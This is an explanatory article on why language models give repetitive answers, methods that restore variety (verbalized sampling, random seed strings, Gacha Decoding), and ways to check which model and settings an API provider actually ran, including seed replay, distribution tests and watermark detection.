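Raising the temperature does not help much with mode collapse. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A all 200 times. On some tasks of this kind, the leading option's raw score was more than 14 points above the next option's. For a gap of 14 points, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is exp(14/T), so at temperature 1 the second option comes up less than once in a million answers. A ratio of 70 to 30 would need a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

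### Fifty answers to the same request

Different answers are easy to count when they are numbers, but not when they are stories or advice, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar the answers were. They had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs, 50 times each, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They then used another program to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared these lists on a scale where 1 means identical.

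For the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) also found an average similarity of 0.8 with newer models, but they show that this is weaker evidence of repetition than it seems. Two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone, so even when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief, their similarity is typically about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. Nobody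 has measured how similar people's answers to these requests are.

Counting how often the same idea recurs gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In data from the original study, which covered 43 other models, the share was 90.2%.

The sampling settings may have removed some of the variety. If "river" has a 90% probability as the next word in a comparison, top-p 0.9 removes every alternative. Jiang and colleagues also tried temperature 2 with min-p, a cut-off that scales with the probability of the most likely token. Even then, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8.

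### Why trained models become narrow

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, usually gives more varied answers than the chat model that developers make from it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this loss of variety to the human ratings that developers use in training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find an answer more helpful when it was more familiar, meaning that a base model gave it a higher probability.

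They describe the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text. Their two estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. Training raises the reward but also penalises the model, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally useful answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to π(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

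This is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose the base model gives "overcast" 60% and "grey" 40%, and both are equally good answers. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and "overcast" rises to 94%.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper's own figures show that it is incomplete. The measured diversity of poems by the Tulu-3 models fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers) and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. Jang and colleagues also found a large loss in a Mistral model whose developers describe no training on human ratings.

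Fine-tuning examples can have very specific effects. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's fondness for lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. The format of chat prompts may also reduce variety. Yun, An and colleagues find in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's text from the model's make answers more alike, even at high temperatures.

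Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which is to ask the model for five answers together with their probabilities. Their direct requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced several in which a woman called Elara vanishes. With the new prompt, the stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out and the death of a DJ. Across poems, stories and jokes, measured diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests.

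Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers at once, since the model can then avoid what it has already written. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list of jokes and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Asking for probabilities too made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or somewhat worse.

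### Random strings with greedy decoding

With both kinds of list, a second request still needs the token sampler to make its list different from the first. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) moved the randomness into the prompt instead. In its method, seed-conditioning, every training example starts with a string of random characters unrelated to its content. After training, the user supplies a new string for each answer, and the model can decode greedily. The "seed" here is text that the model reads, not a number that starts a random number generator.

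They tested the method on four toy tasks with no single correct answer.

| Task | What the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two children and then the parent they share, from a hidden family network |
| Triangle discovery | Three points that are all connected to one another in a hidden network |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of links that form a closed ring |
| Line construction | A shuffled list of links that form a chain |

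In the first two tasks, the model is given only examples taken from the network. All four tasks require planning. Nagarajan and colleagues compare sibling discovery to the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question.

The score is the share of outputs that follow the rules, do not appear in the training data and differ from one another. Suppose a model writes ten outputs. Two are copies of training examples, one breaks the rules, and three of the other seven are identical. That leaves five different valid outputs, a score of 50%. With greedy decoding and no random string, a model writes the same output every time, so its score over a thousand attempts is at most 0.1%.

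With random strings in the prompt, greedy decoding produced many different valid outputs, and longer strings produced more of them. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ordinary temperature sampling without a string scored close to zero because the model kept repeating itself. Adding a string improved the score at every temperature. The score improved because the outputs were more varied, not because the model copied less of its training data.

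The comparison was less fair for a small GPT-2 model. On the two discovery tasks, random strings beat temperature sampling only because the software limited the sampler to the 50 most probable tokens, which excluded part of the vocabulary.

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a random string lets the model settle on one plan at the start. In sibling discovery, the plan z is the choice of parent. If the model has not settled on a parent before it writes the first child, it has to compute

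p(next token | text so far) = Σ_z p(z | text so far) · p(next token | text so far, z)

This means working out what it would write next under every possible plan and averaging the results. If the string has already determined the plan, the model has only that plan to consider. They call this explanation speculative, and they do not know why meaningless strings select different plans.

Unlike Gumbel-max sampling, seed-conditioning does not guarantee the probability of each answer. Random strings may not lead to each answer equally often, or in any other chosen proportion.

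### A string the model writes itself

Seed-conditioning requires special training, but *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a method that needs only a prompt. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then use it to make its choice.

Models often did this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking a remainder. If a model writes "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. To flip a fair coin, the model divides by 2 and gets a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails. For a coin that should land on heads 30% of the time, it divides by 10 and counts remainders 0 to 2 as heads. The remainder is 3, so the result is tails.

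Adding the codes combines the small amount of randomness in each character, so a model that cannot choose fairly between two words directly can still make a nearly fair choice based on whether the sum is even. If each code is even with probability 70%, independently of the others, the sum of ten codes is even with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰, or 50.005%.

The table shows how far the results of 100 flips were from the requested proportions, averaged over ten trials. Distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences in thousandths, where zero is a perfect match.

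| Source of the flips | Fair coin, direct request | Fair coin, with string | 30% heads, direct request | 30% heads, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 4.4 | 117.3 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 69.6 | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 109.5 | 2.5 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |

A model that answered "tails" every time would score exactly 117.3. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to a real random number generator. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail at the arithmetic.

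The string method also made answers to open-ended requests more varied. When the prompt only asked for variety, an average of 4.70 out of eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 were different at a temperature of 0.6. Raising the temperature to 1 increased this to 5.57, while the string method reached 6.19 at 0.6.

These strings still get their randomness from the token sampler. Misaki and Akiba found that strings written at temperature zero became more complex when the model reasoned for longer, but they were still not random, because a second run would produce the same string. A Gumbel-max watermark with one fixed key would also make the string repeat. In another test, Misaki and Akiba put a new random string, generated outside the model, into each prompt. This also made the choices fairer, though less so than the model's own strings did when the requested proportions were unequal.

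### What random strings do for large models

Putting a random string in the prompt adds little variety to recent models' answers to open-ended requests. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with others, including a new one of their own, in *Gacha Decoding*. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of effectively different answers. For 256 answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all the same to 256 if they have nothing in common. Answers below a quality threshold do not count. The table gives the scores for 256 answers to each chat request.

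| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.84 | 1.94 |
| Random string in the prompt | 2.89 | 2.05 |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.10 | 5.11 |
| Random persona in the prompt | 5.54 | 3.22 |
| List of answers | 7.87 | 7.19 |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 9.87 |

With ordinary sampling, 256 answers were equivalent to fewer than two different ones. A random string probably adds so little diversity because, unlike a persona, it gives the model no hint about content. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) classes it as a surface-level change for this reason. These models were also not trained with random strings, unlike those in the toy tasks.

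Gacha Decoding prompts the model to name the decisions that will shape the answer, such as the setting of a story. The model lists at least 24 options for the first decision, and an ordinary random number generator picks one. This repeats for each later decision, with options that fit the earlier choices, and then the model writes the answer. When Geng and colleagues had Opus 4.8 pick from its own lists "at random", the score for 128 answers fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because the model tended to pick options near the middle of the list. Fewer answers passed the quality threshold with Gacha Decoding (79.5%) than with ordinary sampling (94.8%).

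Geng and colleagues repeated the test on open-weight models with greedy decoding. The table shows the scores for two of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 128 answers to each chat request.

| Method | GPT-OSS, temperature 1 | GPT-OSS, greedy | Inkling, temperature 1 | Inkling, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string in the prompt | 3.35 | 3.08 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
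| Verbalized sampling | 6.07 | 3.83 | 3.96 | 1.69 |
| List of answers | 7.62 | 4.71 | 10.11 | 5.90 |
| Gacha Decoding | 10.08 | 9.62 | 11.65 | 11.65 |

Under greedy decoding, the methods that bring in randomness from outside lost little or no variety, while the two that rely on the sampler lost more than a third. Greedy decoding with a random string in the prompt gave more variety than ordinary sampling at temperature 1 without one, which scored 2.41 on GPT-OSS and 2.54 on Inkling.

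Training a model to use the randomness might increase the effect. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on several different good answers to each prompt. They added random noise to the model's internal representation of a few special tokens instead of adding a random string to the prompt. On one set of story prompts, the smaller model's diversity rose from 30.2% to 41.4%. A version trained on the same answers without noise reached 40.1%, so nearly all of the added variety came from the training examples. The noise improved story quality from 41.8 to 51.0 out of 100. The token sampler stayed on, so the experiment does not show what the noise would do under greedy decoding.

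Varied answers therefore need a source of randomness, but it can be in the prompt instead of the token sampler. On batch-invariant software, a greedy model returns one text per prompt, so 128 different answers require at least 128 different strings or sets of dice rolls. Anyone who records these can regenerate every answer exactly. But the answers no longer follow the model's distribution for the original prompt, so a tester can use them to collect ideas or search for failures, but not to estimate how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

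## Replaying an answer from its seed to check what a provider ran

Anyone who has the model and the recorded random numbers can also check what a provider ran. A company that sells access to an open-weight model can save money by quantizing it (storing the weights with fewer bits), and its customers see only the text. Faults can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

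The simplest check is to run the request again and compare the two answers. In the service that *EigenAI* describes, the provider publishes a receipt with the seed and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the answer. An auditor reruns the request in the same software container and compares the hashes. This comparison requires batch-invariant software, whose results don't depend on how requests are batched together. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, works on ordinary software because it tolerates small numerical differences.

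### Scoring a mismatch by its distance from a tie

The provider and the checker first agree on the model, the settings, the sampling code and the seed. The checker feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the next-token distribution at every position in one pass. Processing a finished text this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it. At each position, the checker regenerates the random numbers from the seed, works out which token the trusted copy would have picked, and compares it with the provider's token. The copy computes each distribution from the provider's earlier tokens, even where it would have picked different ones, so one mismatch doesn't cause others.

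With Gumbel-max sampling, the score for a position is the margin

(u_a + T·g_a) − (u_b + T·g_b)

where a is the checker's token, b is the provider's token, u is the model's raw score, T is the temperature and g is the Gumbel noise, −ln(−ln R). If the tokens match, the margin is zero.

For example, "overcast" might have a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, with T = 1. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51 and −0.92, can serve as raw scores. If the seed gives R = 0.5 for "overcast", its noise is 0.37 and its total is −0.14. The table shows three possible numbers for "grey".

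| R for "grey" | Total for "grey" | Checker picks | Margin if the provider wrote "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −1.10 | "overcast" | 0.96 |
| 0.62 | −0.18 | "overcast" | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 1.33 | "grey" | 0 |

Rounding could explain the mismatch in the second row, since a provider whose hardware computed 59% instead of 60% for "overcast" would have picked "grey". In the first row, the provider's model would have had to give "overcast" less than 37%, which suggests a different model, different settings or a different seed.

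The checker caps each margin so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average. It assigns the maximum value to any token that the agreed top-k or top-p setting should have excluded. Because a single token is weak evidence, the checker averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set on trusted hardware.

### Faults found and tokens needed

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. They generated answers to 2,000 chat prompts in each set-up, mostly at temperature 1, and introduced one fault at a time. The table shows the results for Llama when the provider and the checker used the same type of GPU. The last column leaves out tokens that top-k or top-p should have excluded.

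| What the provider ran | Tokens that match | Margin that 1% of tokens exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The declared set-up | 99% | 0.00 |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 97% | 0.24 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 97% | 0.09 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 92% | 1.04 |
| A different seed | 76% | 5.58 |

Even with the wrong seed, three-quarters of the tokens match, because the model usually gives one token nearly all the probability and the random numbers rarely change the choice. The evidence comes from the remaining positions, so the check needs a fair amount of text. For the two smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to find every fault in the table.

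The largest model was harder to check. In the next table, a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores cover only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
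| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

According to the paper's abstract, the method detects 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That score covers all thresholds, including ones at which many honest providers would be accused. With at most 1% false alarms, the score for this model at 300 tokens is 0.977.

The check missed the wrong temperature because the honest runs came from two types of GPU, whose rounding differences were larger than the effect of the wrong temperature. When the provider and the checker used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Averaging can also hide a rare fault. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler choose at random between the two leading tokens 1% of the time. For the largest model, averaging the margins did not reveal the bug, but a score based only on the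 very largest margins did so within 10,000 tokens.

The checker also has to decide which differences to accept. For the largest model, one honest set-up with different software produced margins about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left that set-up out of their main honest group. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that Token-DiFR, when used to look for models that attackers had built to turn malicious after quantization, also flagged honest 4-bit models. A large margin shows a difference from the reference, but not whether anyone meant harm.

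### Checking without the seed

Without the seed, the checker can only judge how plausible each word was, usually by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens. If the provider wrote "grey", which had a 40% probability, that word adds an unremarkable 0.92 to the sum. With the seed, only one of the two words is correct, apart from near-ties. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting some faults, including quantization, took about five to ten times as many samples with cross-entropy as with the seed.

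A dishonest provider can also adjust the average cross-entropy by changing the temperature. On Qwen3-8B, the cross-entropy was 0.38 for the declared model and 0.40 for the 4-bit version. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the 4-bit version's temperature to 0.89, its cross-entropy fell to 0.37, so it no longer looked unusual. In the same experiment on Llama, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, but Token-DiFR still worked because individual words still differed from those the declared model would produce with the same seed.

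The provider could instead send a compressed record of the model's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needs no shared sampling seed. But the record shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could take an answer from anywhere, run it through the declared model once and send a correct record.

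### Checking only at temperature zero

A checker without the seed can still ask for greedy answers and test whether each token was the most probable one. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference.

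A provider can recognise greedy requests from their temperature setting, so it could run the full model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. Greedy checks can also miss an honest provider's mistakes, because a wrong temperature or top-p setting for ordinary requests doesn't affect greedy text. Checking ordinary traffic therefore requires the seed.

### What the checker needs

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's closed models. Their developers could use it to look for faults in their own servers.

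The checker also needs the provider's exact sampling code, because the same seed gives different words under Gumbel-max and inverse transform sampling. The core of that code is usually only a few dozen lines. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open-weight models adopt a common version, such as vLLM's. Providers would also have to let users set a seed for each request, a feature OpenAI is phasing out.

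Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. To replay such an answer, the checker would need the small model and a record of which tokens the large one replaced. Karvonen and colleagues describe a procedure for this but have not tested it.

Watermarking also makes replay harder if a secret key determines the random numbers. To reproduce them, the checker would need the key as well as the ordinary seed, and anyone with the key can write text that carries the watermark.

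### A provider that picks its own seed

A successful replay shows that the provider ran the declared model with the declared seed, but not that the answer is typical. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 20% of the time. Four seeds in five then produce a harmless answer. A provider that chooses the seed can keep trying until it gets one, which takes 1.25 attempts on average, and submit only that answer. Every token passes the check, because the model did produce the answer from that seed. Even if 99% of the answers were harmful, the search would take only about a hundred attempts.

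Testing more prompts does not help if the provider picks a seed for each one. On a hundred prompts like this, honest sampling would give about 20 harmful answers, but a provider that picked its seeds could show none after generating about 125 answers in total.

One declared seed for the whole test is harder to exploit, as long as the software derives separate random numbers for each prompt. Only about one seed in five billion would then give a hundred harmless answers. But the provider could still try 1,000 seeds and declare the one that gives the fewest harmful answers, typically about eight instead of 20.

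Letting the tester choose the seeds stops this search, but a critic who has the weights could then try seeds until one triggers a rare failure, and present that failure as normal behaviour. Finding a failure that has a probability of 0.1% would take about 1,000 attempts.

### Seeds that neither side can steer

Cryptographers have a standard way for two parties to produce a number that neither controls. The provider picks a secret number and publishes its hash, which fixes the number without revealing it. The tester then sends the prompt and their own number. The seed is a hash of both numbers, and the provider reveals its number afterwards so the tester can check the calculation.

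*VeriLLM* (2025) uses a similar order of steps, but to choose which positions auditors check. Each participant first commits to the results of its computation, and a hash of all the commitments then determines the positions. Nobody can predict them early enough to falsify only the results that won't be checked.

Another tool is the verifiable random function. Like the function behind a watermark, it computes random-looking numbers from a secret key, but its owner can also prove that an output is correct. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) explains that without such proof, someone who receives random numbers from another party can't tell whether that party made them up or prepared them in advance. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) proposes a system that uses numbers derived from such a function to choose the tokens. The provider would have to publish the matching public key before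 the test, or it could search for a convenient key instead of a convenient seed. Each request would also need a fresh input.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the most detailed recipe for setting a language model's sampling seed. The client sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The seed is a hash of the nonce, a commitment to the weights, the prompt and the decoding settings, so the provider can't choose it. A provider could still refuse to answer until a new nonce led to a seed it liked. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send the nonce only under an agreement that obliges the provider to answer. These steps protect the client, but they don't protect the provider from a client who has the weights. Nothing in the hash is secret from the client, so such a client could try many nonces in private before sending one.

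Solberg combines this seed with a cryptographic proof that the model produced the answer, which the checker can verify without the model's weights. The proof also covers the stopping rule, so a provider can't cut an answer off just before it turns harmful. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a text of 4,096 tokens, producing the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents, and checking it took 19 seconds.

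The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which predicts text slightly less well than the original. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. For now, this leakage limits the system to open-weight models.

Anthropic has built FlashProve, a system whose proofs hide the weights, but according to Solberg it does not check random sampling. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that would hide the weights and check the sampling.

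### Comparing samples instead of replaying them

Statistical audits need neither the seed nor the provider's cooperation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. They measure the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. The test statistic estimates

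average k within the reference set + average k within the provider's set − 2 × average k between the sets

For one-word answers, k is 1 if the words match and 0 otherwise. Suppose both models describe the sky with one of the same two words, and the reference model says "overcast" 60% of the time while the provider's model says it 80% of the time. Two reference answers match 52% of the time, two of the provider's match 68%, and one from each set matches 56%. The statistic is 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, and it would be zero if the distributions were the same. To judge whether an observed value could be due to chance, the tester can mix the two sets, split them at random many times and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

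Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had themselves quantized or watermarked. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

They then tested 31 versions of four Llama models that nine companies were selling in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had released, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

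Unlike an audit that uses greedy decoding, this test covers the whole distribution, but it gives less detail than a replay and cannot confirm any particular answer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on services that resell access to well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave different answers from the official one. A pass is weak evidence that a service is faithful, and the paper warns against treating it as certification.

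### How a fixed key upsets the comparison

The test assumes that the answers in each set are independent. If the provider uses a Gumbel-max watermark with one fixed key, all its short answers to a prompt are the same, so the average similarity within its set is 1. If the weights are right and the key produces "overcast", the statistic is 0.52 + 1 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.32, four times as large as for the altered model above. If the key produces "grey", it is 0.72. The test would report a difference even though each answer, averaged over keys, follows the model's distribution.

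The report would be right that a user who repeats a question gets less variety than the model offers, but it would be wrong to conclude that the provider had quantized or replaced the model. Semantic caching, in which a server stores an answer and reuses it for similar prompts, could also reduce variety. Fireworks AI, one of the nine companies, disclosed that it used semantic caching.

Asking many different questions once each reduces the problem, but answers to different prompts may still share random numbers for their first words, as they do in vLLM. A tester can also compare the provider's answers with one another before comparing them with the reference. If the provider's answers repeat far more often than the reference model's, something has made them depend on one another or narrowed the distribution.

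### Counting repeats to find a watermark

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, use this kind of repetition as evidence of a watermark. They designed their test for Kuditipudi and colleagues' method, which starts each answer at a random place in a fixed list of random numbers. Two answers that start at the same place are identical, so a list with N places allows at most N different answers to a prompt. The expected number of different answers after n requests is

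N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^n)

Gloaguen and colleagues gave models the prompt "This is the story of" and compared the first 50 tokens of 1,000 answers. Without a watermark, nearly all 1,000 should differ. The formula gives about 251 different answers for a list of 256 places and about 791 for a list of 2,048. On Mistral 7B, the chance of results this extreme without a watermark was about 1 in 10¹⁰⁴ for the shorter list and 2 in a million for the longer one. They estimate the test costs less than 30 cents on a commercial model.

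A second test checks whether the provider keeps a list of used contexts. The tester asks the model to copy a random string and then choose between two fruits. If the software stores contexts across answers, the watermark affects the first choice but not the later ones, so repeating the request shows how the model chooses without the watermark. The tester then waits for the provider to clear the list, or uses new accounts, and compares the choices. A provider that extends its list to protect variety can therefore make the watermark easier to detect.

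Gloaguen and colleagues ran these two tests, and their test for a repeated word preference, on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They found no watermark in any of the three models. In the counting test, Claude 3's answers were so alike that they had to compare 75 tokens instead of 50.

These results are limited evidence about today's models. Anthropic began watermarking in August 2026, and the researchers tested Gemini through its API, while Google has described its watermark in the Gemini chatbots. The counting test is also poorly suited to SynthID-Text, whose last random draw lets long answers diverge. However, the word-preference test did detect SynthID-Text on open models that the researchers had watermarked themselves.

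Desyatirikov used that word-preference test to audit Claude and did not run the counting test. The November retest also covered Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic had watermarked since release, and both showed the same pattern of preferences as Fable 5.1.
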